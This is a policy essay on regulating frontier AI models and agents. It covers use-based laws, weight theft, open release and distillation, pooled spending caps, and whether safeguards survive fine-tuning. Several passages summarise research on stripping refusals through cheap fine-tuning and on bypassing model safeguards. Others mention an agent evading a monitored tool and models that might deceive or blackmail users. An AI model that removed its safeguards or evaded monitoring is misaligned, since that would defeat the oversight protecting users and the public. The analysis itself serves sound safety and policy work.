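A phishing email tries to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may look ordinary, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI safety is not a model property*. It might say that a project is due and ask the reader to open a file. The danger is in the file, which the model that wrote the email never receives. To guarantee that a model never helps with phishing, developers would have to make it refuse to write emails, including legitimate marketing.

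Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for instance, can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most questions someone would ask while making a pathogen are about ordinary bioengineering, so a model that could never help would have to refuse the whole subject. In March 2024, they also thought that the dangerous information was readily available online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. That is less reassuring if a model can supply steps that nobody has published. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers this sort of help.

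The argument is narrower than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also say that their reasoning applies less strongly to accidents and to attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where it is used. The two sides disagree less about whether to have safety measures both inside and outside the model than about which to rely on more.

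The blog post *How should AI be regulated?* supports rules on applications with an analogy from the AI researcher Andrew Ng. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and it makes more sense to regulate those products than the motor. The post also recommends that governments bring companies and other affected groups together to negotiate standards, as railway companies did for track width. One possible standard would require a hidden mark in AI-written text so that teachers could recognise it.

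The motor analogy suits a model that drafts marketing or orders paper bags. But governments restrict some materials before anyone has made a product from them. Enriched uranium has peaceful uses, yet few people would wait to regulate it until a buyer had built something with it. A frontier model may have as many ordinary uses as a motor and also make a few disastrous ones easier, so the analogy can't settle which approach should come first.

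### How many organisations have to comply

Texas's HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025, shows how far a use-based law can reach. It would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill might have covered even advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the ad.

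Suppose the 100 retailers used the same model to screen job applicants. Under a law like this, they might have to write 100 assessments of a model that its developer understands much better. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that the cost would discourage some businesses from using AI and lead others to leave every decision about it to senior managers, even though useful applications often come from staff experimenting.

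A supporter could answer that the retailers may use the model in 100 different ways. One might let it reject applicants automatically, while another might have a person read every application. The developer can't assess that difference from its own test results. It may be better to narrow HB 1709's assessments to final decisions than to drop them. The FRONTIER Act would let states try this, since it preserves their power to regulate deployers and uses, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office.

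### The EU AI Act's fit with agents

Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU AI Act's use-based rules for high-risk systems apply to agents in principle but fit them badly in practice.

An agent that can do almost any office job has no single intended use. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This closes a loophole, but some uses are still hard to classify. For example, it is unclear whether an agent that trains a company's own staff falls under the vocational training category in the EU's AI Act. In a 2023 study of 106 AI uses, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them, though the study came before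 the final Act and did not focus on agents.

The duties also suit simpler systems better than agents. The provider of a high-risk system has to declare how accurate it is, which makes sense for software that recognises images, but an agent that divides limited housing aid among applicants may have no single correct answer to be measured against. The Act also requires risk management throughout a system's life, but only for risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Some failures appear only when an agent deals with real people. When a Claude agent ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Most of the system rules would not have applied to that agent, because running a vending machine would not normally be a high-risk use.

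Deployers have a lot of control over agents because they choose the tools, permissions and working environment, but their duties are fairly light. They must follow the provider's instructions, keep logs, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. The provider must design a high-risk system so that a person can oversee and stop it, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to implement those measures. Companies that make only the tools an agent uses are neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act mostly leaves their obligations to private contracts.

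Gardhouse and colleagues consider the duties on providers of the most advanced models to be the Act's most significant response to unreliable agents. Under the accompanying code of practice, these providers should test models with tools and over sequences of actions. This weakens the case for replacing model rules with use rules. However, the paper is a legal analysis, and the postponed high-risk duties have not begun. Regulators may interpret those duties more usefully than Gardhouse and colleagues expect.

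### Use rules and catastrophic misuse

Terrorists will not comply with a rule requiring impact assessments, and making a biological weapon is already a crime. A use rule may help to punish them afterwards, but it does little to stop them from getting a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some tendencies, such as deceiving people, may develop during training. A duty on the user makes little sense if the model might defraud or blackmail that user.

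Narayanan and Kapoor offer several ways to act sooner. They would have outside groups test what attackers could do with new models, to give defenders early warning. Developers have less reason to test thoroughly, since they may find a danger they can't remove. Anyone who hosts a model, whether or not its weights are public, would also have to monitor and report misuse. Misuse is easier for a host to recognize from hundreds of an account's requests than for a model to recognize from a single request. Suppliers can also refuse to sell weapon-makers the materials and equipment they need.

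These measures would help, but early warning is useful only if defenders have time to prepare. A purely use-based law would let a developer release the model the day after the warning. Hosts cannot monitor someone who runs downloaded weights on a private computer, and a hacker may not need to buy any materials. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model impose large costs on the rest of society. They think developers should bear some of those costs, but say the law has no way to make them.

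### What a regulated company still has to control

A developer regulated under a company-based law still has to decide what its own controls will apply to. Suppose it notices that one customer's agents are looking for flaws in widely used software. It could withdraw the model from everyone, close the customer's account or block only the requests that look like attacks. Brundage notes that the developer would also need to know whether the customer maintains the software and wants to fix the flaws, or plans to exploit them. He accepts that an inspector checking whether the developer was following its policy would have to examine at least some of these systems in detail.

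Under a use-based law, deployers would still face a similar choice between controlling models, agent instances or actions. If the law made the retailer responsible for preventing unauthorised purchases, the retailer could use only approved models, give each of its 40 agents an ID, or check every order. None of these would catch every bad order. The law could leave the choice to the retailer, but a regulator would then need a way to judge whether the retailer had chosen well.

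## Whether controls survive copying

The retailer has to account for how easily software can be copied, whether it approves models, issues agent IDs or checks orders. A developer can turn off a model on its own servers but not a copy on someone else's. A spending cap on one purchasing agent doesn't limit the next agent the retailer starts, but a bank can check payments from both.

### Theft, open release and distillation

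A thief who breaks into a laboratory's computers can get an exact copy of the weights, but the size of the file slows the theft. At one byte per weight, a model with 1 trillion weights takes up a terabyte. Sending it out takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but almost four months at 100 kilobytes a second. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems for this reason, though the most capable attackers on RAND's scale might still succeed. Once the file is out, the other model-level controls do little, because a thief would ignore release licensing and a shutdown order affects only the developer's servers.

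In an open release the developer hands out the copies itself, so weight security does not apply. A licensing authority can refuse permission, but only before publication and only to a developer in its jurisdiction. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes a model permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. Some users want this permanence because it means no provider can change or retire a model they depend on. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

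Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without copying its weights. A developer puts questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" on the answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters article republished by AsiaOne, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about the practice. It describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent distillation, because the answers are what the teacher's developer sells. Training the student still takes computing power, though.

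| Route | Weight security | Licence refused before release | Shutdown of the hosted model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft | Can prevent it | Doesn't stop the thief | Leaves the stolen copy usable |
| Open release | No effect | Can prevent it | Leaves downloaded copies usable |
| Distillation | No effect | Can prevent it if outsiders can't query the model | Ends the questions but leaves the student usable |

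The register of frontier models that Hadfield supports could stop the use of some copies that a shutdown can't reach. As with Hadfield's agent register, businesses would have to check a model's registration, perhaps each time their software called it. Officials could quickly halt most commercial use by suspending the registration, even if the developer was abroad. Hadfield raises the question of whether the law should extend this duty to purely internal use of a downloaded open-weight model. If it did, a suspension would require the 100 retailers in the purchasing example to stop their 4,000 agents. The weights would still work, however, so a criminal with a copy could ignore the suspension.

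### How far open-weight models trail

Even if no one copies a model, its abilities may not stay scarce for long, because other developers catch up and some publish their weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

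On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its lag was 93 days, the time since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had a lag of 177 days. The lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The research group Epoch AI, which uses its own index, puts the average gap since January at four months.

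The gap between open and closed models seems to be somewhat longer in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so open models appeared to be catching up. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found no further narrowing with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. AISI and Barry used different tests, so the trend is unclear.

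Raschka's comparison, like Epoch AI's cyber figures, is with closed models that developers have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the strongest model inside any laboratory and the strongest downloadable model is probably longer than these figures suggest.

### What the delay is worth to defenders

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without the same safeguards. Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026 by giving only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities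 in critical software. About four months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had also judged that the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release, though well behind the strongest American models.

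Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they receive the fix. Mozilla publishes some fixes for its Firefox browser before sending them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that the model GLM-5.3 used about $1,000 worth of computing to work out the flaws from these published fixes and produce an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases. Defenders therefore need time to deliver fixes as well as to find flaws, and publishing a fix can itself help attackers.

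Some observers, including the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, doubt that the delay prevented a disaster. Lambert wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and Lambert saw little evidence of major new harm. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October", Lambert largely stood by this judgement in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), but was nervous about it. Lambert argues that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaw, for example, an attacker would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

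The weeks after GLM-5.3's release were quiet, but that is weak evidence about what would have happened after a release in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent four months fixing software, so the delay may partly explain the quiet.

Four months also helps some defenders much more than others. A browser maker can send an update to millions of people in days. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. AISI warns against using its hacking tests to draw conclusions about other abilities. Four months might not help much against a biological weapon, since there is no equivalent of a software update.

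### How much distillation explains

If distillation is the main way rivals catch up, delaying a hosted model's release also delays their copies. Suppose the United States had required a 60-day review before Anthropic could release Fable 5.1. If Moonshot didn't need Fable's answers to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, Kimi would have come out on the same day, and Fable's 64-day public lead would have shrunk to four days. If Moonshot did need them, the review would have delayed Kimi too. In either case, defenders could have had private access to Fable during the review.

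In a September advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, extracting billions of tokens from them since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it made development much faster and cheaper. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of obtaining the data.

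The agencies base their judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Neither measures how much worse the Chinese models would have been without answers from American models. The advisory also includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

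Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a more plausible case. The agencies say that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Raschka dates Fable 5's public release to around 9 June, and AISI expected K3's weights at the end of July. Seven weeks is enough to fine-tune a model on another model's answers but probably not to train a large one from scratch. Fable's answers could have improved K3 a good deal, but Moonshot must have built most of it by other means.

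Other observers also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

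In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for 3.4 million. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert concluded that DeepSeek's small share would have a negligible effect on its next model, while the other two companies had used Claude much more broadly.

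The stage of training matters too. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post from someone at the AI company Zyphra, says that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which a developer has to do for itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* adds that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that it needs better algorithms and data of its own to overtake the leader.

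Distillation probably explains some, but not all, of how rivals narrow the gap with leading models. If so, keeping a model off the market would slow them somewhat, but it would also deprive everyone else of it. A ban on distillation would be hard to justify because laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions. LawAI, a legal research organisation, quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. A more promising target is the false accounts some companies have used to collect answers for distillation.

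### One principal with many identities

The three companies in Anthropic's February report used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account.

The September advisory describes how such customers avoid being blocked. They send requests through several cloud companies and resellers, including "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from. If a provider blocks one route, the customers' software automatically switches to another. Some also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of customers.

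Copying also makes purchasing agents hard to count. Suppose the retailer copies shop 17's agent to a second computer. If the copy has the same secret key, both instances can pass the supplier's ID check. To the supplier, they look like one agent ordering twice as much, and revoking the ID stops both. If the retailer gives the copy its own ID, the supplier sees two agents and can block one, but the other can keep ordering. Storing each key in a chip that prevents export would stop copies from sharing an ID, but the retailer could still issue as many IDs as it liked.

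A supplier may not need an exact count of agents. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request helps a service very little in deciding whether to allow it. For a purchase, the supplier mainly needs to know who will pay and whether the agent has authority to place the order. To enforce a limit on total spending, someone also has to know which agents share a principal.

The American agencies recommend something similar for distillation. They want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to combine their records, which could show that many accounts belong to one campaign. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. A customer could evade this by starting slowly, but would then need more accounts or more time.

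### Pooling a spending cap

Suppose the retailer also limits each purchasing agent to $2,000 a day. The 40 agents could still spend $80,000 a day in total, and every new copy would add another $2,000. The retailer could instead set a single daily cap of, say, $20,000 for all its agents combined.

| Agent instances | Most they can spend with $2,000 each | Most they can spend from a $20,000 pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
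| 1 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| 40 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| 400 | $800,000 | $20,000 |

With only the pool, one misled agent could spend the whole $20,000 before the other shops opened, so the retailer would do better to cap each agent's spending as well. If each of the 40 shops normally spends $400 a day, together they need $16,000. With a cap of $2,000 per agent, one misled agent could take $2,000, leaving $18,000 for the other 39 shops, which need $15,600. Three misled agents could take $6,000, leaving the other 37 shops $800 short.

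The budget limit in Google's payment protocol, AP2, applies to each signed mandate. A retailer that signs a separate mandate for every shop would still need a cap on the shops' combined spending.

A pooled cap depends on an accurate running total. If $600 is left and two agents each ask to spend $500 at the same moment, a badly designed system might check both requests against the same $600 and approve them. To prevent this, the system has to set aside the first $500 before it considers the second request.

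The effect of a spending limit also depends on who keeps the total. If ten suppliers each allow the retailer $20,000 a day, its agents can spend $200,000 a day. The retailer's bank is better placed to keep the total because it sees every payment from the account. It also knows whose account it is, so it doesn't need a new identifier, which Flanagan worries would let websites track customers from one site to another. American stockbrokers likewise apply credit thresholds to each customer, however many trading programs the customer runs.

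Someone who can pass as several principals can still get a separate pooled cap for each one. If Anthropic had set a generous limit for each account holder, the three Chinese companies could have had 24,000 such limits. Pooled caps should work better for payments than for access to chatbots, because opening thousands of bank accounts under false names is much harder.

### Who runs the action check

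An employee of the retailer might copy shop 17's agent to a laptop to try out a change. The copy includes the supplier login but not the software that checks orders against the $500 limit. The copy can accidentally break the rule by placing a $620 order without anyone at the retailer approving it. If the bank enforces the limit, it will hold the payment whether the original or the copy placed the order.

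| Who runs the check | Complete copy of the agent | Copy without the agent's own checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own software | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| The retailer's payment system | Applies | Applies unless the copy has another way to pay |
| The retailer's bank | Applies | Applies to every payment from the account |

Deployers choose whether to install Progent, CaMeL and KAIROS, the defences against misleading emails and web pages. These systems help a retailer that wants to protect its agents, but a fraudster who copies an agent or downloads a model can leave them out.

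The retailer can make its own checks harder to avoid by keeping passwords and card numbers out of the agent, as in Salfeld-Nebgen's design. If only the retailer's payment system holds the card number, a copy of the agent has to use that system to pay by card.

Banks and suppliers can't take over every check, because they know less about the purchase than the retailer does. A bank sees the amount and the payee, but not whether shop 17 needs more paper bags. The supplier knows what the agent ordered but profits from the sale, so it has little reason to question a large order. The retailer still needs its own check for the wrong goods, and has to make sure every copy of the agent goes through it.

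### Harms that need no outside service

Checks by banks and websites don't affect someone who gets weapons advice from downloaded weights on a private computer. Much hacking work can also happen out of sight. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 could get information about the flaws from fixes Mozilla had already published.

Many copies depend on rented computing power. A model with 1 trillion weights needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than most home computers have. Cloud companies could refuse customers they suspect of planning an attack, but would have trouble identifying them. AISI estimated that one run of its simulated attacks cost about $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's model was less capable, but a purchase that small would be hard to spot among a cloud company's ordinary sales. Distillation further weakens this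 control by transferring some of a large model's skills to smaller ones that need less hardware.

The main opportunity to control these harms comes before the weights are public. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk covered certain closed models but, at that stage, no open ones. Unlike closed models, the open models it left out cannot be recalled once released.

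## Whether controls survive fine-tuning and other changes

An exact copy of a model behaves like the original, so the original's test results still apply to it. In the purchasing example, however, the retailer fine-tunes the model it downloaded, and it may later rewrite its agents' instructions or give them new tools. Each change may alter how the agents behave, so earlier tests or approvals may no longer apply.

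### Why further training weakens refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then train it to refuse dangerous requests, which changes how it answers but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that an ability is extremely hard to remove once pretraining has produced it. Further fine-tuning can therefore undo the refusals without teaching the model anything new.

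*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts an early demonstration from 2023, in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten examples written for the purpose, at a cost of less than $0.20. The method worked on the open-weight Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning for harmless purposes could weaken safeguards by accident.

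Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with extra defences against tampering. Every model could be pushed above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale of 0 to 1, even counting only modified versions that kept at least 90% of their original score on a general test. One defence lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it cut the model's general test score from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though two larger ones were just as vulnerable in a preliminary test.

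Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models in this study more likely to give harmful answers, though the effect was smaller. The retailer could weaken its model's refusals just by training it on past orders. This may not matter while the model only buys paper bags, but the refusal tests in the original model card no longer apply to the model the retailer is running.

A developer that hosts a model can screen a customer's training data, test the fine-tuned model and keep its own filters running, but someone with the weights can skip all three.

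### Testing the worst version before release

A developer can also assume that refusals will fail and test what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered attackers who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They then compared these versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both areas.

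Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. The hacking version improved slightly on professional-level exercises, but the gain was within the margin of error and it still trailed o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the modified versions did not reach the High level.

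OpenAI's test of a modified model is a much better basis for releasing weights than a refusal test, because the result still holds after someone removes the refusals. The result can go out of date, though, because attackers may later find better training data or tools than OpenAI used. It also doesn't apply to the much stronger open models of late 2026. If a similar test found that a modified model was dangerous, training the original to refuse more often would not make it safe to release.

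OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open models and concluded that it added little to what they could already do. The comparison probably overstated even that small addition, because OpenAI had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on this comparison, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

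*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had published tests of this kind before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Teaching a model something dangerous that it never learned takes an attacker more work than removing a refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats, and the stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on biology questions that were harmless but related to dangerous knowledge. The filtered models knew much less about this subject than the unfiltered model, but did about as well on unrelated subjects.

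The filtered models also resisted training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid one of those later safeguards. A retailer could therefore train a filtered model on its past orders without accidentally removing the protection.

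After filtering, the models could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also expect filtering to work for specialised facts but not for tendencies such as being abusive or complying with harmful requests, which a model can learn without rare knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for ten thousand steps of fine-tuning would cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already has suitable training data. O'Brien and colleagues think the data could be the main obstacle, since a fairly harmless research dataset on the subject, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

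Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins rather than text. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for about $80, even in the largest model. Filtering therefore seems most useful where the missing information is scarce or hard to assemble.

Two newer methods, both tested with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, make the missing knowledge harder to restore. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text instead of whole documents. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as it did after "unlearning", which suppresses knowledge after pretraining.

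In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, at intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to pretrain the largest model. The figure can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery.

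The improvement with size is encouraging, but all these models are far smaller than frontier models, and defences often do worse when outsiders test them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported that their defences withstood thousands of training steps or more, while outside testers found that the best methods withstood only several hundred. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four defences, mainly on image models, and found that many failed when the fine-tuning differed from what their designers had expected. A regulator could reasonably treat filtering as a way to make attacks harder, but not as a reason to approve the release of a model that would be dangerous without it.

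### When a modified model counts as new

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, whether a company that modifies another developer's model must test it again depends mainly on how much computation the modification uses. The company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

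Suppose the retailer's downloaded model has 1 trillion weights and took 1.02 × 10^26 operations to train. A third of that is 3.4 × 10^25. If the retailer's past orders come to 200 million tokens, fine-tuning on them takes about:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^8 = 1.2 × 10^21 operations

The retailer is about 28,000 times below the Commission's threshold, so it doesn't become a model provider. That is sensible for the retailer, but the rule also excludes small changes that matter for safety. The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. Maiwald and colleagues consider that enough to recover the missing knowledge, but it is about 600 times below the threshold.

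The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples include releasing weights, letting customers fine-tune the model and adding a feature. The developer would have to publish a new report by the time it deployed the modified model. A developer would therefore have to reassess a hosted model just before releasing its weights.

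The definition is partly circular, because a change counts only if it calls for a new assessment. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to regulations due within 180 days of enactment. It is unclear whether the retailer would count as a frontier developer. Even if it did, it would not have to file a report while it kept the fine-tuned model to itself, because the bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It could have to file one if it sold the model to other shops.

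The draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is clearer because it treats whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. The retailer would therefore be a developer, but it would have to publish a safety framework only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the past 36 months.

Ball's draft would also affect who pays for harm. A court would consider who had "material control", meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct or modify the system in the situation that caused the harm. The retailer has that ability and authority over its purchasing agents, while the original developer can't change weights on the retailer's computers. The draft creates no presumption for or against either company, so the original developer could still be liable.

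The three tests give different results for three hypothetical changes to the downloaded model:

| Change | Commission's guidelines | July FRONTIER text | Ball's draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retailer fine-tunes it for its own use | Retailer is not a new provider | No new report | Retailer is a developer but needs no safety framework |
| Hobbyist cheaply removes its refusals and republishes it | Hobbyist is not a new provider | Unclear | Hobbyist is a developer but needs no safety framework |
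| Company uses 4 × 10^25 operations to improve it and sells access | Company is a new provider | Probably a new report | Company is a developer and needs a framework if it meets the spending threshold |

None of these tests clearly requires the hobbyist to check whether the modified model is dangerous. Lowering the Commission's fraction far enough to cover the hobbyist would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses, and a malicious hobbyist would ignore the rule. It seems more practical to make the original developer test a worst-case version before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did, and to let courts hold people who modify the model responsible for the harm they cause.

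### Agents that change while the weights stay the same

The retailer can change an agent substantially without changing the model. It might instruct shop 17's agent to prefer the cheapest supplier and give it a tool for editing suppliers' bank details. The agent also remembers earlier purchases. Its ID could remain valid through all these changes.

Kaptein and colleagues propose detecting such changes with a cryptographic hash, a short string that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. Their method would work like this for the retailer:

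1. The retailer registers the agent's purpose, owner, risk level and tools, together with a hash of its definition.
2. Before each task, control software calculates the hash of the definition that is about to run.
3. If the two hashes differ, the software refuses to start the task.
4. To change the agent, the retailer registers the new version and retires the old hash.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments testing their proposal. Hashes reliably detect that a file has changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake and adding a tool for editing bank details would both stop the agent. If the retailer updated each shop's instructions once a week, its 40 agents would need 2,080 new registrations a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 350 hours.

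The retailer could hash the tools and the instructions separately, then have a person review every new tool and run new wording through automated tests. If it approved every update automatically, the register would only show that something had changed.

Memory is harder to handle. A hash that covers the agent's memory changes after each of the agent's 25 daily orders. If the hash leaves memory out, a dishonest supplier's false claim could remain in memory and influence later orders while the hash still matched. The retailer could limit what the agent remembers and delete old entries, but the agent would lose some useful knowledge about the shop.

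A hosted model creates another gap because the agent's definition may contain only the model's name, and the developer can change the weights behind that name. The retailer can't hash weights it doesn't have, so it would depend on the developer to announce the change.

The hash check also runs only at the start of a task, so it would miss an agent that later wrote its own email program to avoid a monitored email tool. Kaptein and colleagues recommend limiting high-risk agents' use of code or confining the code, as KAIROS does.

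An agent's behaviour may drift while its definition stays the same. Kaptein and colleagues cite evidence that groups of agents can gradually move away from their original behaviour over long interactions, even when each step looks acceptable. They suggest comparing an agent's record over many tasks with an earlier baseline. The retailer might notice that shop 17 now buys twice as much from one supplier as it did in the spring. It would then need to check whether the agent had drifted or the shop had become busier.

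### Fixed rules and checks that are models

A fixed rule on actions, such as the $500 limit, is least affected by these changes because it works the same way whichever model proposes the order. Kaptein and colleagues want every rule to produce the same decision from the same information. If the retailer records which version of the rule was in force, an auditor can reproduce each decision.

A new model can still make a fixed rule less useful. Suppose the old model sent a reviewer 10 orders a day for approval and the new one sends 100. The rule is working correctly, but the reviewer has a tenth of the time for each order. A new tool might also give the agent a way to spend money that the rule doesn't cover. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules for a while in a mode that records violations without blocking anything. The retailer could also test a new model on past tasks, with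 real payments switched off, before letting it place orders.

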